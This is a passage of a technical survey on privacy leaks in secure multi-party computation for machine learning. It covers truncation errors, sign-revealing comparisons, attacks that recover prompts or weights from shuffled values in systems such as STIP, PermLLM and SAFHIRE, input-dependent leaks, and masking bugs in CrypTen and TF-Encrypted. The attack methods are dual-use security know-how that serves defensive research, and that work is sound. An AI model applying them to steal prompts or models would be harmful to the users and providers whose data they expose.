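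The truncation protocol doesn't round according to an independent coin toss, so a security proof for a larger system that assumes it does is invalid, though the system may still be secure.

Some developers changed the protocol in response. Orca, a system for private training and inference, uses a random truncation that does not draw on the input's own randomness. Others switched to exact truncation, which does not round randomly but requires more communication.

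Santos and colleagues kept the protocol but changed the ideal functionality so that the trusted party no longer guarantees independent rounding, which the protocol couldn't provide. They proved that two existing protocols meet this description, an early one by Catrina and de Hoogh and a more efficient one from a 2020 paper on the edaBits technique. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues interpret the result more broadly, as showing that all earlier schemes can be proven secure.

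The new functionality makes the leak part of the specification, so that designers of larger protocols can take it into account, but it does not reduce what a party can learn. Santos and colleagues gave their proof in the stand-alone model, which considers a protocol running by itself, so a system that runs many protocols at the same time needs a further argument.

### Precision settings that hid the failures

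A failure shifts the result so much that a few can ruin a prediction. In *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that the recommended settings for several systems should have made failures common, yet the reported accuracy was good.

They traced the contradiction to the code of Piranha, a platform that runs MPC on graphics processors. Its recommended setting was 26 fractional bits in a 64-bit number. Truncation was supposed to add a random mask r, but the code always set r to 2²⁶. Adding such a small number to a positive secret never causes a wrap-around, so the failures never appeared in the tests.

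The researchers restored random masks and reran the same networks. They also tried dropping bits from both factors before multiplying them, to keep the product small. The table gives the accuracy of Piranha's two-party version on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

| Network and images | Fixed mask | Random mask | Random mask, truncating first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 69.63% | 12.74% | 69.62% |
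| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 88.31% | 10.60% | 88.29% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 26.39% | 0.45% | 26.35% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 54.89% | 0.43% | 54.92% |

With random masks, the networks did little better than guessing. The three- and four-party versions gave almost the same results.

With 26 fractional bits, a product equal to 1 is stored as 2⁵² before truncation, so truncation fails with probability 2⁵²/2⁶⁴, or once in 4,096 times. A network that truncates 100,000 such values for one image would have about 24 failures, each shifting a value of 1 by 4,096. With 15 fractional bits, truncating the same product would fail about once in 17 billion times.

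The fixed mask was also a privacy problem, because anyone who has read the code can subtract 2²⁶ from the opened value and get the secret. Such a program may be good enough for measuring speed, but a service that used it for real data would reveal every number it truncated.

The accuracy figures all come from Piranha's code, although Zhou and colleagues list other projects in which these failures received little attention. The simplest remedy is to use fewer fractional bits. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues note that many systems use 12 to 16 such bits, and that a follow-up to the comparison protocol Bicoptor suggested 15 for 64-bit numbers. Truncating before multiplication allows more precision but requires two truncations per product.

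### Choosing a truncation method

Using fewer fractional bits makes failures rare, and exact methods rule them out but add more overhead. The table gives the overhead of one truncation for 64-bit numbers with 13 fractional bits and 128-bit cryptographic keys, calculated from formulas that Zbudila and colleagues collected.

| Method | Parties | Bits sent per party | Rounds | Large errors possible |
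|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureML | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Cheetah | 2 | 832 | 6 | No |
| CrypTFlow2 | 2 | 10,048 | 7 | No |
| ABY3, local method | 3 | 64 | 1 | Yes |
| ABY3, prepared masks | 3 | 2,428 | Grows with the length of the numbers | Yes |

Only the last of these resists a malicious server. Most of its overhead comes from preparing the masks, which the servers can do before a request arrives.

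Comparing truncation methods by the resources a single truncation uses can be misleading, because a method that allows large errors needs extra bits, called slack, to keep them rare. Fantastic Four, which presents a four-server protocol, compares two kinds of random truncation. One needed a single bit of slack, while the other needed 80-bit numbers to be equally reliable, which took twice as long to compute with on 64-bit processors.

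Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues tested both kinds, along with exact methods, on a range of networks, datasets and number sizes. They also built a version that mixes methods across layers. Using only 32-bit numbers, it matched the accuracy of ordinary floating-point computation, over 80%, for VGG-16 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The truncation added no communication once a request had arrived.

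Part of the saving came from the handling of average pooling, a layer that replaces several values with their mean. The public number used for the division can have fewer fractional bits than the data, which keeps the product smaller. Models trained with AdamW, an optimisation method that shrinks the weights during training, also had fewer truncation failures because smaller weights lead to smaller products.

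### A check that tolerates small errors

ABY3's local method sends very little data, but the server that distributes the new shares can send false ones. Paul (2024) explains in *Attacking ML inference via malicious MPC party* that this is the only step a malicious server can exploit, because the servers do everything else locally.

MaSTer (Zbudila et al., 2024) adds a consistency check to the truncation step. It resists one malicious server out of three and needs no masks prepared in advance. Each server sends 64 bits per truncation, the same as in the semi-honest version. In training, MaSTer cut preparation time per pass through the data by up to a factor of ten. For a network that detects irregular heartbeats, it roughly doubled total throughput.

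The check can't require exact results, because honest truncation is sometimes off by one in the last place. A malicious server can therefore add or subtract 1 there, usually without being detected. Zbudila and colleagues allowed the adversary to do this in the ideal functionality and proved that MaSTer otherwise provides security with abort.

The possible damage depends on the precision. With k fractional bits, the dishonest server can shift a value by 1/2ᵏ. Suppose a neuron receives 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, and the servers truncate every product separately. If the dishonest server shifts all the products in the same direction, the neuron's sum moves by the amount in the middle column.

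| Fractional bits | Shift if the servers truncate every product | Shift if they truncate only the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.06 | 0.0039 |
| 13 | 0.096 | 0.00012 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.000015 |

Summing the products first and then truncating once gives the server far less influence. These figures are upper limits because the server risks detection with each change it makes.

Paul tried to exploit the tolerated error with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The attack starts from an altered image that a three-layer digit-recognition network misclassifies. The attacker then processes the original image and uses errors of ±1 in the multiplications to push the network's output towards its output for the altered image. The attack's success depends on the precision, and Paul compared 9 to 16 fractional bits.

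In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on the MaSTer Truncation Protocol*, Zbudila, Abidin and Preneel (2025) tested three attacks on private inference. These are named the adversarial example, destination and optimisation attacks in their software, KULeuven-COSIC's *MaSTer Attack*, which runs them at different precisions on models for digits, small photographs, heartbeats, voices and obesity levels.

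Zbudila, Abidin and Preneel found that the attacks had a negligible effect under realistic constraints. Some settings and network designs were more vulnerable, but the researchers concluded that MaSTer is robust in practice. This fits the earlier finding by MaSTer's designers that high enough precision protects a model.

A real MPC server would also have trouble making adversarial examples, because they are usually tailored to a particular image and the server can't see it. Paul's attack largely avoids this obstacle. The servers in Jagielski and colleagues' backdoor experiments couldn't see the data either, but they could add errors of any size, not just in the last place.

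The result for inference may not hold for training, where small errors can build up. With 13 fractional bits, a server that pushes one weight in the same direction at each of 10,000 training steps could move it by about 1.2. Later updates would probably correct some of this, and the server would risk detection at each step.

### Comparisons that reveal the sign

Truncation can also help build comparisons. *Bicoptor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses it to find the sign of a hidden number. Dropping one bit after another from 23 gives 11, 5, 2, 1 and 0, so the last nonzero result is 1, while for −23 it is −1. The parties don't know how many bits the number has, so they compute all the truncations and search for a 1 or −1. A random shuffle and a random change of sign keep the answer hidden.

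This takes two rounds of messages, compared with about nine in ABY3 for 64-bit numbers. The rounding error of one doesn't spoil the result, because the researchers proved that a 1 or −1 still appears. A large truncation error could spoil it, so the original version needed long numbers.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues later found a way to remove the large error in comparisons. In the example with the secret 20, the failed result was 197 instead of 5. These numbers differ by 192, a multiple of 64, so they are equal modulo 64. If the parties keep only the result modulo 64, they remove the error without exchanging any more messages.

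The drawback is that the parties then hold shares modulo 64 rather than 256, and would need another protocol to convert the shares back before using them in ordinary multiplications. A comparison needs only the sign, so it can work with the smaller numbers. Doing this and reducing the input to seven bits cut the communication for one ReLU from 8,768 bits to 704. For most models, accuracy did not noticeably change.

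After Bicoptor was published, another group raised concerns about the security of its sign protocol. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues replied that the published description had left out a standard step called resharing, in which the parties replace their shares with new random shares of the same number. Zhou and colleagues consider this step too routine to need mentioning. But a programmer who implemented the protocol exactly as published would have omitted it, and the truncated shares would all have come from the same original share.

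In SCSDF, a three-party framework for private inference from 2020, two parties do most of the computation and the third helps them with comparisons. The framework's designers claimed that it was secure against one semi-honest or one malicious party, but *Privacy Leakage in Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Inference* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the comparison protocol itself reveals the sign of every input to the third party.

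The third party is supposed to learn nothing, but the messages it receives depend on the signs, so no simulator could fake them. The security claim was therefore wrong even for a third party that follows the protocol. SCSDF's ReLU and sigmoid protocols rely on this comparison, so they leak as well.

The sign of a single value reveals little, but a network compares thousands of values for each image. The output of a convolutional layer keeps the layout of the picture, so a map of positive and negative values can show the outline of an object. Wei and colleagues tested the leak on handwritten digits, small photographs and portraits from the Chicago Face Database, and in every experiment they recovered private data that the protocol was supposed to hide.

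Checks against tampering would not have prevented this, because the third party learns the signs without sending a false message. The comparison protocol has to change, and Wei and colleagues proposed and demonstrated possible fixes.

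## Speed-ups that reveal intermediate values

SCSDF revealed the signs of intermediate values by mistake, but other systems deliberately reveal intermediate values, usually in shuffled order, because computing activation functions and attention on hidden values is very slow. Researchers have since recovered prompts and information about weights from shuffled values. Some other speed-ups skip part of the work for certain inputs, so the amount of work done can reveal something about the input.

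### Why activations and attention are slow

The nonlinear functions between the matrix products are the slow part of a Transformer layer under secure multi-party computation. Softmax turns attention scores into weights using exponentials and a division, layer normalisation needs a square root, and GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU. An ordinary processor spends little time on these functions, but parties that hold only shares have to approximate them with polynomials and comparisons, which takes many rounds of messages.

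*DegreeSpar* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that private inference on ViT-Base, an image classifier, took 373 seconds over a 400 Mbit/s network with a 4-millisecond delay. The nonlinear functions took about 250 of those seconds. A single input to BERT-base can take more than 1,000 seconds over a wide-area network, according to *SecDTD* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026). Both models have only about 100 million parameters. PUMA takes five minutes per token for a language model with 7 billion parameters, so a 300-token answer would take roughly a day.

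### Computing on shuffled numbers

Functions such as ReLU treat every number separately, so the order of the numbers doesn't matter. This means a computationally heavy step can be replaced with an ordinary calculation on shuffled values. Suppose the hidden values are 3, −2 and 5. One party picks a secret order, and the other receives 5, 3 and −2 in the clear. The second party applies ReLU, which gives 5, 3 and 0, and the two parties then undo the shuffle to get 3, 0 and 5. The same method works for softmax and layer normalisation, which use a whole row of numbers, because shuffling the row changes only the order of the results.

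Designers argue that this is safe because nobody could guess the order. A row of 4,096 numbers has more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰ possible orders.

*PermLLM* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines shuffling with MPC. The model's provider and the user hold additive shares of every value and multiply them using Beaver triples from a third party. For each nonlinear function, the provider chooses the order in which the values are shuffled, and the user computes the function on the shuffled values. The system uses homomorphic encryption only at the end, when the user looks up which token its choice stands for. On a network with a 10-millisecond delay and 1 Gbit/s of bandwidth, it produced a token about every 3 seconds with ChatGLM-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. One layer of similar width took 0.12 seconds, compared with 11.45 seconds for PUMA.

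PermLLM's second shortcut is to replace modular shares with floating-point ones, because graphics processors work best with floating-point numbers. Each new share is the true value plus noise about 100 times as large. It therefore still carries some information about the secret, unlike a modular share, which is random and unrelated to it.

STIP, from *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (2023), relies on shuffling instead of MPC or homomorphic encryption. The model's developer shuffles the rows and columns of the weight matrices and gives the result to a separate company that runs the server. The user turns the prompt into vectors, shuffles the entries of each vector in a matching order and sends them to the server, which runs the model as usual on plain but shuffled numbers. The developer and the server's operator must be independent, and the paper acknowledges that the protocol fits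 poorly when a cloud company develops its own models.

In STIP, the shuffles cancel when the server multiplies queries by keys to get attention scores, so the server sees the true scores. Centaur, from *CENTAUR* (2024), uses MPC to prevent this. The developer and the server hold additive shares during most of the attention step, and the developer sees shuffled values only at the nonlinear functions. The model is as accurate as in ordinary inference. *CENTAUR* describes the result as "a practical level of privacy".

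*Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) presents SAFHIRE, which uses homomorphic encryption. The server computes each linear layer on encrypted data, shuffles the outputs and returns them. The client decrypts them, applies ReLU to the unencrypted values and encrypts the results for the next layer. This avoids the slowest operation in fully homomorphic encryption, and SAFHIRE was up to 7.6 times faster than a system that keeps all data encrypted.

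| System | Cryptography | Who sees shuffled values | What the shuffle should hide from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PermLLM | MPC, with homomorphic encryption for the final lookup | User | The model |
| STIP | None | Server | The prompt and the model |
| Centaur | MPC | Developer | The prompt |
| SAFHIRE | Homomorphic encryption | Client | The model |

### Recovering prompts from shuffled values

An attacker can guess the prompt one token at a time and check each guess against the shuffled values, without needing to find the secret order. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues showed this in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) and published the attack together with a defence in *Hidden No More* (2025).

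The attack relies on the fact that, in most current language models, the values computed for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. These values form the token's hidden state, a vector of a few thousand numbers. If the hidden states are not shuffled and the attacker has the model's weights, the attack works as follows.

1. It runs the model on every possible one-token prompt, up to the layer it has observed.
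2. It compares the results with the first hidden state. The closest match is the first token.
3. It keeps that token, tries every possible second token after it, and compares the results with the second hidden state. It continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

Guessing a 50-token prompt one token at a time from a vocabulary of 120,000 takes at most 6 million guesses, whereas trying every complete prompt would take about 10²⁵⁴. Thomas and colleagues used a language model to try likely tokens first, which cut the average to about 100 guesses per token. Recovering a 50-token prompt typically took around two minutes.

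Shuffling the numbers inside a hidden state hardly helps, because the attacker can sort the observed and calculated values before comparing them. Suppose the attacker observes (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) and calculates (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) for "cat" and (0.9, 0.1, −0.4) for "dog". The observed state and the one for "cat" both sort to (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8), so they match. If the order of the tokens is shuffled too, the attacker compares each guess with all the remaining hidden states. Only the first token's hidden state depends on a single token, so the state that matches a one-token guess must come first.

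In practice, the match is never exact, because floating-point calculations differ slightly from one processor to another. The attacker therefore accepts a guess when the total difference is below a threshold. This works only if different tokens rarely produce similar hidden states.

The researchers tested the attack on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), using 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens and six layers of each model. They shuffled both the tokens and the numbers inside each hidden state, as PermLLM does for softmax and layer normalisation. Depending on the layer, the attack recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts in full and without error for Gemma, and 97.6% to 98.9% for Llama. It partly recovered many of the rest. Smaller tests without shuffling, on prompts of over 200 tokens, gave results similar to those for short prompts.

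Deeper layers offered little extra protection. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion by a different method. Its attack adjusted a trial input step by step until the input's hidden states resembled the observed ones. It recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt almost completely from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, though these values had not been shuffled.

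#### Which systems the attack breaks

The server in STIP has shuffled states and the shuffled weights it needs to test guesses. It lacks only the table that turns tokens into vectors. In many models, this table is the same matrix as the last layer, which the server has in shuffled form. In other models, the server can collect the vectors from users' requests over time. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the attack works on STIP and, for similar reasons, on Centaur.

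They also list PermLLM as broken, but this claim is less convincing. Zheng and colleagues had anticipated an attacker who matches shuffled values against possible inputs, and pointed out that only the user sees those values. A user who carried out the attack would recover their own prompt, and would first need the model's weights, which PermLLM hides from them. The attack would matter if someone changed the design so that the provider or another server computed the nonlinear functions.

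STIP and Centaur also came with a theoretical argument based on distance correlation, a statistical measure of how strongly two quantities are related. According to this argument, a shuffled hidden state is on average no more closely related to the input than a single number computed from the input would be. The designers concluded that nobody could reconstruct the input, but a single number can be enough to pick one entry from a list. Thomas and colleagues proved that a pair of quantities with a lower distance correlation can be easier to reconstruct from each other than a pair with a higher one. The argument also treats each token separately, whereas the attack exploits the way each state depends on earlier tokens.

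#### Adding noise to the shuffled values

Noise could make the hidden states of different tokens harder to tell apart. Thomas and colleagues tried several changes to Gemma with both kinds of shuffling in place. In the table, a similarity of 1 means the recovered text is identical to the prompt. Benchmark scores slightly above 100% are within the test's normal variation.

| Change | Similarity of recovered text | Benchmark score relative to the original |
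|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% |
| Small noise (0.01) | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Large noise (0.1) | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Rounding the model to 8 bits | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Rounding the model to 4 bits | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Adding a small amount of noise appears to be a low-overhead fix, but only when combined with shuffling. With noise alone, the similarity was still 0.93. The researchers warn that an improved attack might defeat the combination. They also did not break shuffling across the whole table of hidden states, where any number can move to any position. PermLLM uses this kind of shuffling for functions such as GELU.

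Thomas et al.'s own defence, *Cascade* (2025), divides the tokens among several parties and is orders of magnitude faster than cryptographic schemes. They found it secure against their attack and earlier ones, but this is a weaker guarantee than a proof against every attack.

*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack in which the number of possible orders is again a misleading measure of security. The attack targets KV-Cloak, which protects the vectors that an ordinary language-model server stores for later use. The attacker submits a prompt that repeats one token, so the stored vectors in a block are identical and shuffling changes only the position of a marker that KV-Cloak adds. A block of 16 vectors has about 21 trillion possible orders, but the attacker sees only 16 different results, and the differences between them reveal the secrets that KV-Cloak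 reuses.

With those secrets, Yi and colleagues recovered the tokens in 3,000 real prompts, though they didn't directly recover the tokens' order. They found the same collapse in PermLLM and in the code Thomas and colleagues had released for shuffling tokens. The full attack depends on reused secrets, so the collapse alone doesn't show that an attacker could read prompts from those systems. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability.

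### Recovering weights from shuffled values

In SAFHIRE, the client sees the shuffled values, so the threat is to the model. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) showed how a client can learn the weights in each column of a layer by choosing its inputs.

SAFHIRE relied partly on the small random noise that homomorphic encryption adds to every result. The true values lie on a grid, such as the multiples of 1/256, and the noise must stay below half a grid step for the client to decrypt them correctly. The client can therefore remove the noise completely by rounding to the nearest grid point.

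Suppose a layer has the weights

W = [3 −1; 2 5]

where the semicolon separates the rows, and the biases (1, 0). The grid step is 1, so the noise is less than 0.5. The server picks a new order for each reply.

| Client sends | True output | Client receives | After rounding and sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.9) | 0, 1 |
| (1, 0) | (4, 2) | (3.8, 2.3) | 2, 4 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (4.7, 0.1) | 0, 5 |

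The first query reveals the biases. Each later query reveals one column of weights plus the biases, so a layer with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. Kim and Lee proved that no method can recover these sorted columns for every possible layer with fewer than d queries.

The client now has three sets of numbers, but it can't tell which numbers belong to the same output. The bias 1 could be part of either the 4 or the 2, so the first column could contain the weights 3 and 2 or the weights 4 and 1. The second column is ambiguous in the same way, which leaves four possible layers, even ignoring the order of the outputs. Without biases, the client would learn the exact weights in each column, but still not which weights belong to the same output.

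If the server uses the same order for all three replies, the client can recover the whole layer. With the two outputs swapped each time, the rounded replies are (0, 1), (2, 4) and (5, 0). Subtracting the first from the others gives (2, 3) and (5, −1), which are the true columns with their entries swapped. Since the order of neurons doesn't matter, this is a complete copy of the layer. According to Kim and Lee, SAFHIRE keeps one order for a whole session, so a client that could send all its queries in one session could recover more than sorted values. Their theorem guarantees less because it also covers a server that changes the order every time.

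In deeper layers, the server first undoes the previous shuffle, so the client doesn't know which column its query reaches. This doesn't matter if the order stays fixed for a session, because the client still reaches every column once. If the server changes the order for every request, the client reaches columns at random and needs more queries, about 5,400 for the widest layer of ResNet-20, an image classifier with 270,000 parameters.

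Kim and Lee ran the attack on ResNet-20 using the encryption software that SAFHIRE is built on. They recovered the sorted columns of all 21 layers without error, using 5,712 queries, or about one for every 47 parameters. An attack by shifted shares needs far more queries when the service returns only labels, but it also recovers the position of each weight. In simulations, Kim and Lee's attack also worked without error on eight larger image networks and on a vision Transformer.

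For layers below the first, the client has to send made-up values instead of the ReLU results it should have computed. A semi-honest client wouldn't do this, but SAFHIRE's threat model lets clients send anything and includes no check on what they send.

#### What an attacker can do with sorted weights

Kim and Lee show that sorted columns are distinctive enough to identify a model, although they don't give the attacker a working copy of it. SAFHIRE's designers had regarded a leak of the overall distribution of weights as harmless. Kim and Lee trained 20 copies of ResNet-20 from different random starting points and, using only the first layer, could tell every pair apart. They also fine-tuned 15 models from five of these networks and matched all 15 to the right parent. A client could use this method to learn which public model a company's secret model was fine-tuned from, and then attack the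 public version.

The evidence that the leak helps an attacker train an imitation is weaker. Adding information from the sorted weights raised the imitation's accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points. But in a control experiment, column sizes from an unrelated model worked almost as well (74.0% accuracy, compared with 74.7%). Most of the gain therefore seems to come from knowing what the weights of such a network generally look like.

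#### Why more noise doesn't solve the problem

SAFHIRE based its security argument on differential privacy, which limits how much a change in one input can alter the probabilities of what an observer sees. Kim and Lee object that this guarantee compares different inputs to the same model, whereas hiding the model requires different models to look alike. They also argue that the guarantee fails even for inputs, because noise that stays below half a grid step can never make two different grid values look the same.

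The server could add more noise and accept some wrong values. On ResNet-20, noise 100 times the limit left accuracy unchanged at 82.2%, but Kim and Lee still identified all 20 models. At 1,000 times the limit, they identified only one, and accuracy fell to 59.0%. The client could repeat each query and average the replies. Five repeats at that noise level reduced the average error from 0.92 to 0.38.

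Kim and Lee say their theorem doesn't cover the three other systems. They exclude STIP and Centaur because the client sees only the final output, and PermLLM because it shuffles the order of tokens rather than a layer's outputs. But Zheng and colleagues describe PermLLM as also shuffling the numbers within each token's row, so Kim and Lee's reason for excluding it doesn't settle whether a variant of the attack could work.

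Gazelle and Delphi avoid this leak by keeping intermediate values secret-shared. However, they need the garbled circuits that shuffling was meant to replace, and a malicious client can still shift its shares.

### Work that depends on the input

An MPC program normally performs the same steps for every input, so the number and size of the messages reveal nothing about the data. Ordinary models save time by doing less work on easy inputs. If a private system does the same, the other party may learn something about the data from how much work is left, even though every value stays hidden.

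#### Dropping tokens

Many words in a text contribute little to the result, so a Transformer can discard them after a few layers. CipherPrune, an earlier private system, drops every token whose importance falls below a fixed threshold. It hides which tokens it drops, but the number that remain depends on the input and is the same each time that input is run.

Cai and colleagues warn in *SecDTD* that these numbers form a fingerprint of the client's text. Because the server owns the model, it could calculate the numbers for any text it suspects the client sent and compare them with those it observed. Two texts may well have the same fingerprint, but a match would still narrow down the possibilities.

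SecDTD removes the fingerprint by always dropping half the tokens, so a text of 128 tokens shrinks to 64 and then to 32 regardless of its content. To decide which half to drop, the parties must find the median importance score without revealing any scores. An earlier method sorted all the scores under MPC, which takes 13,824 operations for 256 tokens. SecDTD instead compares the scores with randomly chosen ones to narrow down the median. Every token takes part until the end, including those already selected to be kept or dropped, so neither party learns how any two tokens rank. This was up to 16.9 times faster than sorting, and the complete system ran up to 4.47 times faster than one that drops nothing.

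Keeping a fixed number of tokens also makes encryption more efficient. If one ciphertext holds 16 tokens, a threshold that leaves 17 requires a second ciphertext for a single token. But with a fixed number, the system drops half of a text even when nearly every word matters.

DegreeSpar uses training data to choose in advance how many tokens to keep at each layer, and makes those numbers public. Classifying film reviews with BERT took 110.6 seconds with DegreeSpar and 167.3 seconds with CipherPrune, with almost identical accuracy. Part of the difference comes from simpler approximations of softmax and GELU, but the result suggests that hiding token counts that depend on the input needn't make a system slower.

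#### Choosing experts

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks, called experts. A small router sends each token to one or a few of them, so the model can have many parameters without using them all for every token.

In most two-party systems, the server applies its own unencrypted weights, so it would have to know which expert the router chose in order to run only that one. Experts tend to receive different kinds of tokens, so the choices reveal something about each word of the prompt. The server could run every expert and use the protocol to select the right result secretly, but this would remove the speed-up.

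*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects the expert's weights under encryption before using them. Suppose three experts each have a single weight, 3, 7 and 4, and the router has chosen the second. The parties hold shares of the selector (0, 1, 0). The client encrypts its share and sends it to the server, which adds its own share inside the encryption. The server then computes 0·3 + 1·7 + 0·4 and gets an encryption of 7, without knowing which expert it came from. It applies this encrypted weight to the encrypted input.

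Multiplying two encrypted matrices takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted matrix by an unencrypted one, but SecMoE does this for only one expert. The server still has to go through every expert's weights to select that expert, though this needs no further messages. When Shen and colleagues scaled a model up by a factor of 63, the running time grew by a factor of 15.2. SecMoE was 1.3 to 3.8 times faster than the best earlier protocols in their main tests. Like SecDTD, it assumes that both parties follow the protocol.

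#### Stopping early

Some networks have several exits, each with its own small classifier. If the classifier at an early exit is confident enough, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers. The running time then reveals which exit an input took.

*Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest cloud provider can turn this into a deliberate leak by training the network so that inputs with a chosen property leave at a particular exit. For example, a model that estimates age could send photographs of white men to the second exit. The provider then only has to time each request to identify the exit, which the researchers could do with over 99% accuracy.

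The tests covered ten properties on four image collections. On average, 79% of the inputs that the attack flagged had the property, and the attack flagged 71% of all inputs that had it. The model's accuracy on its real task fell by less than 1.3%, so a customer would have little reason to suspect anything.

Tian and colleagues aimed this attack at ordinary cloud inference, where special hardware or a contract keeps the provider from looking at the data, and did not test it on MPC. A private inference protocol with visible early exits would probably be easier to attack, because the server takes part in every layer and would know when the computation stopped without timing it. Unlike a timing leak in cryptographic code, this leak comes from the model's design, so more careful programming wouldn't remove it. To hide the exit, the parties would have to run every layer for every input and select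 the right answer secretly, which would cancel the time saved.

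## Software errors and weak randomness in MPC libraries

An implementation of a secure protocol can still leak its inputs if it omits a step. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the program can still return the right answer. Lin and colleagues built MPCGuard to find them, and it detected the previously mentioned leaks in 12 of 29 protocol implementations. They tested three widely used frameworks: CrypTen, developed by Facebook; TF-Encrypted, developed mainly by Alibaba, OpenMined and Cape; and MP-SPDZ, a general-purpose framework. CrypTen is still a common baseline for new systems. *CrypTorch* (2025), for example, reports its speed-ups relative to CrypTen.

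### Training a classifier to find leaks

MPCGuard turns the comparison between the real and ideal worlds into an experiment, which works as follows.

1. It picks two secrets that are as different as possible, such as a number and the same number with every bit flipped.
2. It runs the program 2,000 times on each secret, with fresh shares each time, and records everything one party sees.
3. It trains a neural network to tell from these records which secret the program was processing.
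4. It trains a second network on only the inputs and outputs that the party would see in the ideal world.
5. It tests both networks on new records. If the first is right more often by at least 10 percentage points, the tool reports a leak.

If the program doesn't leak, neither network can do better than chance. With 800 test records, the chance of a 10-point gap is then about 0.0032%. Lin and colleagues tested five pairs of secrets for each of the 29 implementations, so the chance of one or more false alarms in these tests was about half a percent. A further test checks whether a party can predict if another party's output share is odd or even.

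Standard neural networks mostly failed at this task. A secret may appear only as the sum of two numbers that each look random, and a single record from TF-Encrypted contained 9,664 values. The researchers therefore designed a network with one branch for arithmetic and another for bit operations. It detected 12 leaks, while three standard types of network found one between them. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, found 10.

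To locate a leak, MPCGuard repeatedly shortens the records until it finds the shortest ones that still reveal the secret. It then reruns the program and identifies the function running at that point. A complete test took between about 1.5 minutes and 2.5 hours, most of it spent running the protocol.

The 12 leaks have four causes:

| Cause | Leaks | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Missing masks | 1 | CrypTen: multiplication with replicated sharing |
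| One party generates the shared randomness | 5 | CrypTen: multiplication with additive sharing, and all four comparison and equality protocols |
| Constant values instead of random ones | 2 | TF-Encrypted: comparison and equality with replicated sharing |
| Truncation that leaks by design | 4 | All three frameworks |

Eight of the twelve leaks occurred because developers implemented a protocol incorrectly. In the other four, developers correctly implemented published truncation protocols that reveal the direction of rounding.

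### Multiplication without masks

CrypTen's three-server multiplication left out the random mask that each server should add to its result before passing it to a neighbour.

Suppose the servers compute modulo 16 and the secret x = 5 is split into the shares 11, 4 and 6. The first server holds 11 and 4, and the second holds 4 and 6. The other factor, y = 3, is split into the shares 1, 1 and 1. The first server knows all three because its operator supplied y.

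1. The second server computes 4·1 + 4·1 + 6·1 = 14 and sends this to the first.
2. The first server knows the first two products, so it subtracts 8 and gets 6, the share of x that it was missing.
3. It adds 11 + 4 + 6 = 21, which is 5 modulo 16.

With a mask of 9, the second server would have sent 7 instead of 14. The first server wouldn't have known the mask, so it couldn't have worked out the missing share.

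A company that supplies data and also runs one of the servers could use this error to steal a model by recovering each secret weight that the servers multiply by one of the company's inputs. A server that doesn't know all of y's shares learns less, but it still gets an equation linking the missing shares of x and y.

The fix was to restore the three masks. Ordinary tests would not detect that they were missing, because the masks always sum to zero and the product is correct without them. A developer might even mistake them for unnecessary work.

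### Random numbers that one party already knows

CrypTen's multiplication with additive sharing uses Beaver triples, but the code let the first party generate them by itself, so that party knew the numbers that were supposed to hide the inputs.

In the earlier example of Beaver multiplication, the parties used a = 7 and b = 9 to multiply x = 5 by y = 3 modulo 16. They opened d = x − a = 14 and e = y − b = 10. If the first party generated the triple, it can learn both secrets without deviating from the program. It adds 7 to 14 and 9 to 10 to get 21 and 19, which are 5 and 3 modulo 16.

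The same mistake affected CrypTen's comparisons and equality tests. These convert between values shared as bits and values shared as ordinary numbers, using daBits, which are random bits shared in both forms. The parties mask a secret bit with a random one and reveal the result, so whoever generated the random bit can recover the secret bit. In a comparison, this can expose the sign of a hidden value.

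The repair has a trusted third party generate the triples and daBits. Neither computing party can then unmask the other's data alone, but either could do so by colluding with the third party. If no suitable third party is available, the two computing parties need to generate the randomness together using oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption. Speed measurements that rely on a single party or dealer to make the triples exclude the time this joint generation takes.

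### A generator that always returned the same number

TF-Encrypted's error was in a function meant to return a random number in a given range. The function counts the values in the range, divides a raw random number by that count and adds the remainder to the lowest value. For the range from −128 to 126, the count should be 255.

The code first converted both limits to unsigned bytes, which can't be negative, so −128 became 128. It then computed 126 − 128 + 1 = −1. If the result had been stored as an unsigned byte, it would have wrapped around to 255, the correct count. But the developers had declared it as `auto`, and the compiler inferred a type that allows negative numbers, so the count stayed at −1. Dividing a whole number by −1 never leaves a remainder, so the function always returned −128.

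The comparison protocol used these values as masks when it combined secret bits, so some bits of the other parties' inputs leaked. The error also affected the equality test, where the gap between MPCGuard's two networks was only about 11 percentage points, just above the threshold for reporting a leak. The one-word fix replaced `auto` with the unsigned type.

According to Snyk's *Insecure Randomness Affecting tf-encrypted package* (2023), TF-Encrypted users had to upgrade to version 0.9.1 to fix an earlier randomness flaw.

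### Which repairs reached users

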